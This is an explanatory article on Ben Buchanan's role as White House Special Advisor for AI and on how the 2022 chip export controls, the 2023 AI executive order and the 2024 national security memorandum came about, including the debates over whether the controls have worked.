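# Ben Buchanan and the Drafting of the 2023 Executive Order and 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI

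## Ben Buchanan and the post of White House Special Advisor for AI

Ben Buchanan is an American scholar of cybersecurity and statecraft who worked in the White House throughout Joe Biden's presidency, from 2021 to January 2025. In June 2023 he became the White House Special Advisor for AI, a staff post in the office of the president's chief of staff. He held the post while the administration wrote the October 2023 executive order and the October 2024 national security memorandum, which contained most of its policy on artificial intelligence. *Ben Buchanan*, a biography published by Penguin Random House, describes him as leading "the development and execution of AI policy". He certainly worked on both texts, but so did many other people, several of them much senior to him, and separating his contribution from theirs takes some care.

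Biden signed Executive Order 14110 ("the 2023 order") on 30 October 2023. In a public conversation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, transcribed in *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan said the order covered healthcare, hiring, housing and public safety, with only a little on national security. It gave federal agencies a long list of tasks with deadlines. It also required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests, under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require information and action from industry for national defence. The order calls these systems "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. People in the field more often say "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model near the best performance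 available at the time. The order also led to the AI Safety Institute, a body in the Commerce Department's standards agency that tests advanced models and writes guidance. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The 2023 order had called for a companion text on national security, and Biden signed it on 24 October 2024 as National Security Memorandum 25 ("the 2024 memorandum"). It mainly addresses how the military and intelligence agencies should adopt frontier models and how the United States should keep its lead in building them. Buchanan began his summary at CSIS by noting that the Defense Department had paid for the early development of nuclear weapons, space technology and radar, so the government understood those technologies and could steer them. Private companies fund frontier AI, and the government has little control over what they release.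 The memorandum was an attempt to work out how agencies could adopt a technology they had neither invented nor funded. It also dealt with voluntary testing at the AI Safety Institute and electricity for data centres.

### What the two kinds of document can do

An executive order and a national security memorandum are both written instructions from a president to the executive branch. Agencies have to follow them, Congress does not vote on them, and the next president can cancel either with a signature. The two differ mostly in form. The government numbers executive orders in a public series and prints them in its official gazette, the Federal Register. A national security memorandum deals with defence, intelligence and foreign policy, and parts of it may be classified. It usually passes through the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates those fields under the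 national security adviser.

Such instructions have much more force inside the government than outside it. The Government Accountability Office's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) found that the responsible offices had carried out all 13 of the 2023 order's management and hiring requirements that it checked. But a president cannot use either document to give an agency a power or a budget that Congress has withheld, and can compel a private company only if a statute already allows it, which is why the 2023 order invoked the Defense Production Act.

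Buchanan discussed the limits of executive authority in a June 2024 interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), a forum with its own podcast. The government could make developers send safety-test information to the Commerce Department, but it could not make them tell the public what data they had trained on, require watermarks on AI-generated images or text, or insist on better security for AI systems. Companies had only promised to work on watermarking. The executive branch had few powers over copyright, since the Copyright Office belongs to the legislative branch and the courts would decide much of the rest. Buchanan said that how much the government could compel was "ultimately a congressional question". Biden had asked for legislation from the day he signed the order, and the next day he discussed it with four senators in the Oval Office, with Buchanan in the room. Eight months later,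 by Buchanan's account, few bills had moved. Because Congress was passing little, the order and the memorandum had to set most of the policy, which made any role in writing them more important.

### From Georgetown to the White House

Buchanan took undergraduate and graduate degrees at Georgetown University and then, on a Marshall Scholarship, a doctorate at King's College London, according to the biography in Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*. He first studied hacking between states. In an interview recorded in late 2025, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he recalled that he turned towards AI around 2015 because cyber operations had come to look like a cat-and-mouse game, while AI raised larger questions. About a year later he was at Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, writing a primer called "Machine Learning for Policymakers".

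He returned to Georgetown to teach in its School of Foreign Service. MIT Technology Review's speaker biography *Ben Buchanan* lists him as director of the CyberAI Project at the university's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, and as the author of *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) and *The Hacker and the State* (2020). By 2020 he was arguing in print that compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, mattered more than data in the competition with China.

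Several people from CSET joined the new administration in 2021. CSET's *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles* announced that its founding director, Jason Matheny, would serve as deputy assistant to the president, coordinator for technology and national security at the NSC, and deputy director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House office that advises the president on science and technology. Records behind the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) show that Matheny then hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to the federal government. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it each month. Buchanan calls this a leave from his professorship. Critics later objected to the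 donor that funded CSET.

Short biographies tend to run his White House titles together. He held at least three:

- **Assistant Director for Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence, at OSTP.** He still had this title on 2 October 2023, the date of a staff list from OSTP (2023).
- **Director for Technology and National Security, at the NSC.** His host at CSIS placed this before the special adviser's post. Neither CSIS nor the Knight First Amendment Institute gives dates for it.
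- **Special Advisor for AI, in the chief of staff's office.** Legal Tech News' *Former White House Special Adviser* (2025) dates this from June 2023 to January 2025, and the Washington AI Network gives the same starting month.

The staff list shows that Buchanan's roles overlapped. OSTP still listed him as staff four weeks before Biden signed the 2023 order and some four months after he became Special Advisor. The Cipher Brief's *White House Top AI Advisor on Disinformation, China Threats* likewise introduced him with both roles. His name is missing from the annual lists of White House Office personnel that the White House (2023) and the White House (2024) sent to Congress, but that proves little, because Tarun Chhabra, a senior NSC official throughout, is missing too. Most likely, Buchanan worked for the chief of staff's office while formally remaining an OSTP employee. This would probably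 not have seemed odd in that White House, where Matheny held three titles at once.

Bloomberg Law's *Biden Artificial Intelligence Aide Departs White House Tech Team* (2023) reported that Alexander Macgillivray left the government on 8 June 2023, the same month Buchanan was appointed. Macgillivray had effectively run OSTP's technology team and helped to write its earlier AI Bill of Rights, but there is no sign that Buchanan took over his job. By 20 June the chief of staff's office was meeting several times a week on AI, according to a Politico story preserved by the American Presidency Project. The centre of the work seems to have been moving from OSTP towards the chief of staff, and Buchanan moved with it.

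### A post with no powers of its own

The post of Special Advisor for AI was not created by statute, did not require Senate confirmation, and came with no budget or agency to run. By contrast, OSTP's director and up to four associate directors hold statutory posts that require Senate confirmation, as AIP's *Office of Science and Technology Policy* explains. The Senate confirmed Arati Prabhakar as director in September 2022.

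His formal rank was modest as well. The White House staff ranks, from lowest to highest, are special assistant, deputy assistant and assistant to the president, and none of them appears in Buchanan's known titles. Elizabeth Kelly, whom he called a key partner in the 2023 order, was a special assistant to the president when Buchanan took up the post. But an official from the Trump White House told Statecraft, an interview series about policymaking, that below the top rank what counts is who is in the room and who knows what is going on. The official was describing a different administration, but there is no obvious reason this would be less true of Biden's.

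An exchange about electricity best shows how the post worked in practice. At CSIS the host asked Buchanan what tools he had for speeding up power supply to data centres, when private firms were paying and many of the obstacles were state and local rules. He replied that in September 2024 the chief of staff, the national security adviser and the director of the National Economic Council had called in the heads of AI, chip, data-centre and utility companies to find the bottlenecks, and that the White House had then pressed agencies to process permits faster. Every step depended on the standing of someone above him. Buchanan acknowledged this, saying that the government moves much faster when the chief of staff cares about something.

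Buchanan was not involved in all of the administration's AI work. He did not work on the December 2024 export control that restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. Export controls require a government licence to sell listed goods abroad. A firewall kept the chief of staff's office out of investigations into individual companies. He also missed the June 2024 G7 summit at which the Pope spoke about AI. When the Washington AI Network's host teased him for this, he gave the memorandum, then due on 26 July, as his reason.

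As special advisor, Buchanan took part in drafting. The 2024 memorandum instructed his own office to study AI and energy, and at CSIS he joked that this was "the tasking that we gave to ourselves", before adding that the president had given it to them very directly. White House staff do write the instructions that a president signs, including those addressed to themselves. Buchanan also spoke with Biden about AI and joined the talks with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. He told ChinaTalk that he had "more control" on the domestic side, working with the chief of staff's office, than in his earlier roles. His example was a recruitment drive that brought probably more than a thousand people into agencies in 2023 and 2024.

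### The officials above and beside him

Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, ran the office where Buchanan worked and insisted that AI policy move faster than government usually does. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, "oversaw national AI policy", according to Tech Policy Press' *Bruce Reed*. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, headed the NSC staff and unveiled the 2024 memorandum in a speech. All three held the top staff rank of assistant to the president.

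Prabhakar, the OSTP director, also held that rank and headed Buchanan's office, according to the October 2023 staff list. Biden turned to her, among other experts, with questions about AI, according to Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be…* (2023). Chhabra, another former CSET fellow, was the NSC's senior director for technology and national security and later its coordinator for the same field; the matching titles suggest that Buchanan had worked under him there. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo ran the department that administered most of what directly affected companies: the chip controls, the safety reports under the Defense Production Act and the AI Safety Institute, whose senior staff she named.

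The publisher's claim that Buchanan "led" AI policy looks too strong given the other people involved. Reed has at least as strong a claim to having led it. Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan* describes him as "responsible for coordinating" the administration's actions on AI, which fits a post whose holder could call meetings but not give orders. Most of that coordination ran through the interagency process, in which departments comment on a presidential document and agree to it through meetings and written clearances.

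Buchanan explains his rise more modestly than his publisher does. He told ChinaTalk that he did not get the job by knowing the most about AI, since many people at a company such as Anthropic could go much deeper. His "comparative advantage" was that he understood the technology well enough to explain it to people outside the field. He named Biden, Sullivan and Reed, who had "to manage the entire world" and wanted a crisp account of this one part of it. He was describing himself a year after leaving office, and no one else in the conversation tested his account. Still, it suits the post, because an adviser who cannot command has to persuade, and a clear explanation can do much to frame a decision when his superiors know the subject is important but have no time to study it.

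Buchanan said that in 2021 he had no feel for how to get a decision through the departments, such as whom to call, how to run a meeting, or how to build a coalition of agencies. He had imagined that someone, perhaps the president, simply decided and the rest followed. In one meeting a colleague called him "Professor Buchanan" and told him that he had worked out the theory, and that the people around the table were dealing with practice. He learned the practice on the job and singled out Chhabra as a model for it.

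## The argument about computing power and the 2022 chip controls

Before he joined the government, Buchanan argued, in testimony and in print, for restricting China's access to the chips behind modern AI. He had come to this view fairly recently. In *Machine Learning for Policymakers*, the primer from his Harvard years, Buchanan and Miller (2017) paid far more attention to data than to compute, which has no heading of its own. They described a 2001 experiment in which the amount of training data mattered more to a program's accuracy than the choice of method. They attributed the success of Google and Facebook partly to data the companies had gathered cheaply, and they urged governments to encourage the sharing of useful data.

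Two years later, Buchanan told the Senate Banking Committee where export controls on AI might work and where they would probably fail. In *Export Control Reform Implementation*, Buchanan (2019) divided machine learning into data, algorithms and computing power. Companies already guard their data, and the government has better tools for protecting its own, such as classification. Researchers mostly post new algorithms online, and several decades of attempts to control the export of computer code had usually been futile. Computing power depends on hardware, which is tangible and so easier to control. He concluded that if export controls had any role in AI, it would be on this hardware, and probably on the machines that make specialised AI chips. The United States would have to act together with its allies, he added, because so much of the engineering expertise was abroad.

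He later wrote up the three-part division at CSET as the "AI triad". *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* summarizes it in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Buchanan acknowledged that computer scientists had long used the same division. His contribution was to use it to sort policy options. His example was GPT-3, a text-writing model from OpenAI. Its engineers filtered almost a trillion words, devised an algorithm with about 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and ran it on high-performance computers for days.

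In the summer of 2020 he brought the argument to a wider readership in a Foreign Affairs article, which Al Majalla reprinted in full as *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*. He wrote that policymakers treated compute as a "boring commodity" while they worried about data and algorithms, both areas where China did well. Yet by OpenAI's count, the compute behind the top AI projects had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Chips had become faster, developers had learned to run many of them together, and some chips were now particularly suited to machine learning. All of this was increasingly expensive. A new chip factory could cost upward of $20 billion, and some of its machines more than $100 million each. China had been trying to build a competitive chip industry since 1977 but still imported 84 percent of its chips. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States held more than 90 percent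 of the market for chipmaking equipment.

Buchanan suggested restricting exports of certain chips or equipment, alongside more spending on research. He also raised the main objection, that a lack of Western competition "could simply help China build its industry in the long run". He therefore thought equipment was the more promising target, because China was less likely to be able to build it on its own. The Trump administration had set a precedent in 2018 by pressing the Netherlands to block the sale of a single $150 million machine to China.

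His books bear less directly on the subject than the testimony and the article, which contain the policy itself. *The Hacker and the State* (2020) argues that governments get more from cyber operations by quietly spying, sabotaging and disrupting than by using them to send threats. Its picture of rivalry as a daily contest for advantage fits the argument about chips well enough. In *The New Fire* (2022), he and Andrew Imbrie use the triad to explain AI and then ask whether the technology will favour democracies or autocracies.

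### What the scaling laws added

The 2019 testimony explained why a government might be able to control compute, but had less on why compute should matter so much. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he became convinced of compute's importance between 2018 and 2020, as the scaling laws became clear. These are regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, its data and the compute used to train it. He said the strongest technical signal was a paper that OpenAI researchers published in January 2020.

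Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of very different sizes and measured each one's loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. When developers divided a given amount of compute sensibly between a bigger model and more training, the loss L followed a simple curve:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the compute and C₀ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11 percent. The relation showed no sign of flattening over a hundred-million-fold range of compute, though the team expected that it eventually would. The shape of the network, such as its depth or width, had little effect on the loss within wide limits. Data did not look like much of an obstacle either, because the team estimated that ten times the compute required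 less than twice the data. Researchers at DeepMind revised that result in 2022 and found that data has to grow about as fast as the model.

Together with the facts about the chip industry, this formed the argument for controlling chips. More compute reliably gives better models, so whoever can buy the most compute can expect to have the best models and can plan for it years ahead. Compute comes from chips, which are physical goods that someone has to make, ship and install. Only a handful of companies, all in the United States or friendly countries, can make the best chips, and they depend on even fewer toolmakers. A few governments acting together can therefore limit how much compute a rival gets, while nobody can limit a rival's access to algorithms that researchers publish online.

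The scaling paper supports only part of this. On its curve, a developer with a tenth of the compute ends up with a loss only about 12 percent higher. Kaplan and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and their equations don't show how much a 12 percent difference matters to an army or an intelligence agency. A better algorithm can also make up for some missing chips. Buchanan took GPT-3, which came out in May 2020, as evidence that large investments in compute bring new abilities as well as a lower loss. He and his colleagues later relied on the same link between compute and capability for the reporting thresholds in the 2023 order.

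### Taking the argument to Jake Sullivan

Buchanan was one of several people at CSET thinking along these lines. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, a CSET paper by others at the centre, also judged that controls on chipmaking equipment would probably be highly effective, because the existing makers were in a few allied democracies. Saif Khan, a prominent advocate of restrictions at CSET, joined the NSC in April 2021. Chhabra and Teddy Collins had commented on a draft of Buchanan's 2017 primer. Buchanan named Khan, Chhabra, Collins and Chris McGuire to ChinaTalk as the small group that arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced about compute.

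By Buchanan's account, they took their case to Sullivan when few senior people were thinking about AI. The White House was busy with covid, Afghanistan and then Ukraine. Sullivan gave them "a lot of rope", and in 2022 the administration decided to act. The interagency process took much of the time in between. Buchanan found it a slog but did not think it unreasonable, since the government was proposing to cut China off from the best products of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, then worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Nvidia was unhappy, and he said he and his colleagues had to push back against corporate lobbying.

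Buchanan has told this story at least twice, at CSIS and to ChinaTalk, both times to hosts who admired the policy. He shares the credit widely, and he claims none for the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, which he credits to Chhabra and Khan. He told CSIS that he left chipmaking equipment to other experts, but he has not otherwise explained which parts of the export rules he worked on. It is well established that he argued for the controls from inside the government, but it is unknown how much of the detail came from him.

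Sullivan (2022) announced the change of strategy at a technology conference on 16 September 2022, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He said the United States had long followed a "sliding scale", under which it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in certain key technologies. He said this approach no longer suited the times and that the country should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some of those technologies.

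Two weeks later, Chhabra explained the choice of targets, as Brookings' *Global China* (2022) records. He said it made no sense to restrict something that a rival could replicate overnight or that a company in a third country would sell instead. He argued that controls belonged on technologies that take years and deep engineering experience to reproduce, and his main example was chipmaking tools. This is close to the test that Buchanan had applied in 2019, although Chhabra mentioned AI only briefly, saying it belonged "to some degree" among the computing technologies that mattered most.

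### The rules and the reasons for them

Part of the policy became public on 1 September 2022, when news emerged that the government was blocking Nvidia and AMD from selling high-end AI chips to China. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes several weeks of confusion and criticism before the complete rules appeared on 7 October.

The October rules covered certain top-end chips, including Nvidia's A100, and the tools needed to make them, as Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China…* (2023) reported. They also covered advanced memory and manufacturing "know-how", according to Phenomenal World's *Cold Controls* (2023). Other provisions limited sales for Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories, and the help Americans could give those factories. For chips, the administration relied on the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington control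 goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Without that rule, the controls would have had a large gap, because Nvidia's best chips are made in Taiwan.

The administration made two major revisions to the 2022 controls. The original rules required a licence only for chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia kept selling to China by slowing the data exchange, first in the A800 and then in the H800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange test, so both chips needed a licence, and added a limit on performance density, roughly a chip's computing power divided by its area. On 2 December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an AI processor and supplies it with data, and applied the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment.

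The administration publicly justified the chip controls on military grounds. Gregory Allen, Buchanan's host at CSIS, pointed out that Chinese procurement records showed American processors being used in work on nuclear weapons and their delivery systems. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the justification also covered code-breaking. The law requires an administration to give reasons of this kind before it can use its export powers, but it doesn't have to give all its reasons.

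Allen asked Buchanan in December 2024 whether frontier AI had been among the unpublished reasons for the controls. Buchanan answered only for himself. He said he had believed since before he entered government that compute was central to AI and that AI was central to national security. Others could explain their own thinking in 2022, he said, and the military facts were "kind of all you need". A year later, out of office, he said more. He told ChinaTalk that the whole group had come in with convictions about computing power, and that the scaling laws and GPT-3 had been enough to act on. He still held that the published reasons were true, and that people could support the controls without expecting artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental work.

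Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, puts it more bluntly. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* quotes his view that "the real cause" of the 2022 controls was the NSC's conclusion about what advanced chips would do for progress in AI. Buchanan's second account nearly confirms that this was the real reason for the staff who proposed the policy. It is harder to know how much the wider argument influenced Sullivan and Biden, who also had the military case before them and could have acted on that alone.

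Allen suggested that allies might have been easier to persuade if the 2022 rules had explained the role of compute in AI as plainly as the 2024 memorandum later did. Buchanan replied that allied governments were probably reading Sullivan's speech rather than the regulatory filings.

### What Buchanan would do differently

Buchanan describes his own view as "always maximalist", and accepts that Sullivan had to balance concerns that a specialist could ignore. He told ChinaTalk that in hindsight he would have used the 2023 performance-density measure in 2022 and restricted high-bandwidth memory earlier. He would also have wanted a tougher line on chipmaking equipment. The more aggressive option was to apply the foreign direct product rule to equipment from the start and ban nearly all of it from China. The administration chose instead to negotiate with the Dutch and the Japanese. His interviewer,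 Jordan Schneider, noted that equipment exports to China had doubled after the controls took effect, and that officials might list one Chinese factory while the one across the street could keep buying.

This regret is rather awkward because in 2020 Buchanan had called equipment the most promising place to act. The administration was strictest on finished chips, where he had expected diminishing returns.

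His position on allies has shifted too. In 2019 he told the Senate that the controls had to be multilateral to work. In 2022 the United States acted first, and Japan and the Netherlands followed with controls on equipment. Buchanan told CSIS that the team was proud of this, though he took no personal credit. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that Washington pushed the two unwilling countries into joining and that both still resist parts of the rules. Allen wondered whether the West needed something like its Cold War system, in which any member could veto another's sale to the Soviet Union. Buchanan doubted it and preferred to act first and persuade allies afterwards. By late 2025 he wished the United States had negotiated less.

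Enforcement was the other weak point. By the end of 2024 the press had reported large-scale smuggling of AI chips into China, and it had emerged that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had been producing AI chips for the Chinese firm Huawei. Buchanan would not discuss individual cases at CSIS but agreed that weak enforcement would threaten the logic of the whole policy. He told ChinaTalk that the best counterargument was that the government could not enforce such rules, because companies could easily hide behind subsidiaries and the Commerce bureau in charge was chronically underfunded, though he had never heard anyone make this argument at the time. He rejected it because he thought the government could build the capacity. That may be right, but the smuggling reports suggest that it had not yet done so.

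Buchanan now advises Anthropic, among other companies. Anthropic has publicly supported chip controls, so he has a commercial connection to the question as well as a record to defend.

### Whether the controls have worked

Early verdicts from specialists were often favourable. Two months after the announcement, Rasser and Wolf (2022) judged in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* that the administration had got the scope, the scale and above all the timing right, despite some flaws. Kevin Wolf was not a neutral judge, because he had been a leading advocate of restrictions at CSET, and nobody could yet measure the controls' effects.

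Since then critics have focused on how Chinese companies responded. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to advances that came from better memory management and synthetic data (training material that other models generate) and did not need the most advanced chips. It also cites the Mate 60 Pro, a phone Huawei released in 2023 despite American controls on 5G technology. On this view, the controls encourage the innovation they are meant to prevent, and they matter less as smaller models spread and the race comes to depend on who can put AI to use fastest.

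The evidence is real, but some of it concerns the design of the rules more than the principle behind them. A phone is weak evidence that China can make AI chips in the huge numbers that training requires. And DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models drew wide attention in early 2025, reported training its V3 model on H800s, the chips that Nvidia had designed to pass the 2022 rules. Its engineers did get a great deal out of limited hardware, as one would expect if algorithms can partly replace compute, but they also had better hardware than a well-drafted rule would have allowed.

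Miller (2025), in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, proposed three tests of the controls: China's ability to make chips, the sophistication of its models, and its share of the market for AI infrastructure. He argues that the controls made a large difference on the first. Without them, he writes in AI Frontiers, Beijing would probably have invested heavily in SMIC, its main chipmaker, which would then have made more advanced AI chips than any company except TSMC, outproducing Samsung and Intel. Western companies would have invested less in anticipation. This claim can't be tested directly, but Miller offers a useful comparison with older types of chip. China could freely buy the tools to make those, and he finds that its expansion has driven down investment elsewhere.

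Miller and Chatham House can both be right, because a country short of chips can still produce good models, especially if it is content to follow the leaders. The gap in total computing power is the measure closest to what Sullivan asked for, and American Compass' *Trump's Reversal on AI Chips Is a Historic Blunder* maintains that the data show the strategy succeeding by that measure. The case for the controls looks strongest on chipmaking and total compute and weakest on the quality of Chinese models, where the 2020 article had most led readers to expect an effect.

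The controls also affected companies unevenly. Makers of chipmaking equipment warned of a "death spiral", but the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* found that their first two years under the controls were very good for business. If Schneider's figure is right, sales to China were probably one reason. Nvidia lost customers, although it may gain from whatever hinders its Chinese competitors. The same analysis describes a risk that China, if it depends less on Taiwanese factories, may think it has less to lose from a conflict there. Beijing also retaliated. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes a cycle in which China restricted American access to a growing range of critical minerals and rare earths.

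Both parties in Congress welcomed the controls, and for several years the pressure was mostly to tighten them. But in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. The argument has continued, and in June 2026 David Feith told the Senate Banking Committee that export controls were important to preserving the American lead (*AI and the American Dream*, Feith 2026). Feith is a former NSC senior director for technology and national security, the post Chhabra had held.

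Much of the disagreement is about how far AI will advance. According to Brookings, Sullivan and Tal Feldman argued in January 2026 that many decisions about chips depend on whether one expects progress to accelerate towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, or to level off for a long period. If progress accelerates, a lead would be hard to copy, and the United States should tighten the controls as far as it can enforce them. If it levels off, selling chips and keeping the revenue is easier to defend. Buchanan denies that the policy depends on such forecasts and calls it "a robustly good action" regardless. He has a point about nuclear and military uses, which do not require superintelligence. But those uses justify only a certain amount of lost trade and retaliation, and it is hard to see how one could decide whether the present amount is worth it without some view of how far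 AI will advance.

He is more cautious about what the controls can achieve than the 2020 article was. He told ChinaTalk that even the best argument for a lead in compute is that it gives a country time, and that the country gets "zero points" if it fails to use it. He thinks compute helps American companies build the best models, but that the United States could still fall behind if its military and intelligence agencies are slow to adopt them. In a later Foreign Affairs essay, he and Collins warned that the American way of developing AI was "reaching its limits" and called for a new bargain between technology companies and the government.

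## How the 2023 order was drafted and who took part

The 2023 order had many more authors than the chip controls, which began with a few specialists who persuaded the national security adviser. Nearly every department cared about some part of the order's wording. The chief of staff's office had also been working on AI since the spring of 2023, before Buchanan became Special Advisor.

The drafters could build on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 73-page white paper on how automated systems should treat people. OSTP had published it in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Alondra Nelson led the work. The Blueprint was not binding, and Diamond reported for CNN in June 2023, in *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, that several people who had advised the White House on AI worried that the administration was not giving the subject enough attention.

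### From a demonstration to a plan

In early April 2023 Biden sat in the Oval Office with Zients, Reed, Prabhakar and other advisers while an aide typed requests into ChatGPT. They asked it to summarise *New Jersey v. Delaware*, a Supreme Court case about rights to the Delaware River, and turn it into a Bruce Springsteen song. Prabhakar recalled in TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024) also asking for a legal brief and an explanation for a first grader. Biden then turned immediately to how people would use the technology, what other countries were doing and what the risks were. Landers and Barr (2023) reported in ABC News's *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* that aides also showed him deepfake videos of himself and an AI-generated image of his dog.

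TIME probably overstates the importance of this demonstration when it suggests that the order might not have happened without it. Diamond reports that AI had been a clear priority in the West Wing for weeks by then. *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* (Ambrose, 2023) reports that the president's council of science advisers also met him privately on 4 April to discuss AI. The fakes may have had a more specific effect. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report on the signing, attributes Biden's insistence on labelling and watermarking AI content to his concern about false images and sounds.

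The chief of staff's office ran frequent meetings on AI, and Biden's closest advisers regularly discussed it at their Saturday strategy sessions. One of the officials' first jobs was to list the existing regulations that could apply to AI and find the gaps. Buchanan described the same approach to the Washington AI Network, saying that AI was "not a get-out-of-jail-free card" for discrimination that was already illegal.

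Just before the order came out, a senior official said at a briefing that Biden had asked his team to find every lever and pull them all. Helen Toner of CSET, who attended, recounts this in Henshall's *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023). Biden's request helps explain the order's length and content. It ran to 63 pages and consisted largely of instructions to agencies to use powers they already had, carry out studies or write guidance.

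Officials chose executive action partly because they expected little from Congress. They told Diamond that some aspects of AI would need legislation, but they also remembered how Washington had failed to regulate social media early on. When Biden signed the order, Congress was still early in its debate, and the House had just elected a speaker after three weeks without one. Biden acknowledged in the order that more legislation is needed, as the law firm Mintz (2023) noted.

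The White House was planning executive orders by June, when several legislative efforts had barely begun. Officials were acting on a correct prediction that Congress would be slow. They had spoken of several orders to come over the summer, but Biden signed one very large order at the end of October. It is unclear whether the White House merged the others into it or dropped them.

### The voluntary commitments

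While the staff worked on executive action, the White House also asked companies for promises. In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris invited the heads of leading AI companies to the White House. Biden told them their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". The administration also announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes, as O'Brien and Boak reported.

According to Buchanan, the meeting was held to discuss the need for voluntary commitments, which White House staff then worked on with the companies. Seven companies signed up in July and eight more in September. They promised to have independent testers attack their systems before release, a practice called red-teaming, and to look for security threats as well as bias and other harms to society. They also promised to publish reports on the test results, an idea Buchanan credited to civil society (the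 nonprofits and campaign groups that follow the industry).

Nobody could fine a company for breaking its promises. Buchanan answered that the companies had made them to the public as well as to the president, so anyone could read the companies' reports and complain. He pointed out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published long reports with their major releases. This is reasonable evidence that the companies kept the promise that was easiest to check, but it doesn't show that their tests were good.

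The order's reporting duty built on these commitments. Buchanan told CSIS that the G7, a group of seven large democracies, also drew heavily on them for the code of conduct it released the day Biden signed the order. The companies had therefore helped write a text that influenced both the order and the code.

Much of the negotiating probably took place before Buchanan had settled into his new post. Diamond reported as early as June that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would announce commitments the following month. Buchanan says "we" when he describes the talks, but he does not distinguish his part from anyone else's. He may have taken part while in his earlier White House jobs.

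In August the administration started a two-year competition to find and fix flaws in important software with AI. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran it with help from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America's Critical Software* (2023). The competition combined Buchanan's two subjects, and he was still OSTP's assistant director for cybersecurity and AI. He very likely argued for it, but his part in setting it up is hard to establish.

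### How an order gets through the government

A long executive order usually goes through a slow clearance process, though a president can sign one that a single aide wrote overnight. One White House office "holds the pen", meaning it keeps the master copy and decides which suggested changes to accept. Under rules President Kennedy set in 1962, a draft goes to the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB sends the draft to the departments it would affect and checks whether they could carry it out with the money they have. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel then reviews its form and legality on the attorney general's behalf. White House lawyers usually follow the text from the start. The Office of the Federal Register checks the final version before the president signs it.

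Departments comment on the draft in detail. They may object that a deadline is impossible, that a task belongs to someone else, or that the law does not allow it. Staff settle most objections by rewording the draft. If they can't, the dispute goes up to deputy secretaries, then to Cabinet secretaries and senior White House aides, and finally to the president.

Few details of this stage of the 2023 order are public. Biden's Cabinet discussed AI at two meetings. Landers and Barr reported that at one of them Biden urged its members to work together on recommendations, and that the Commerce and Homeland Security departments took the lead on those concerning national security. A White House official told them that Biden had instructed his advisers to take the time they needed. That seems to conflict with Zients's account that the president wanted everyone to move faster than government normally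 does, though Biden may have said both.

The order's use of the Defense Production Act raised a difficult question for the lawyers. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the Air Force and the Army, told Henshall that this use was "very aggressive" and open to legal challenge. He doubted that anyone would sue, because nearly all the companies affected were already cooperating.

Police use of AI also seems to have caused trouble. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Blueprint at OSTP, told Boak and O'Brien that law enforcement, including at the border, had been one of the biggest challenges inside the government. The order asked the attorney general for a report on AI in criminal justice and did not ban facial recognition. White House staff often ask for a report when departments cannot agree on a rule, and that may be what happened here. Toner gave Henshall a different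 explanation, that much of criminal justice is outside the executive branch's control.

On Thursday 26 October Biden met his aides in the Oval Office to review and finalise the text. The meeting was planned for 30 minutes but lasted 70, in a week that also included a mass shooting in Maine and the war between Israel and Hamas. Its length suggests that Biden was interested, but nobody has said what he changed, if anything.

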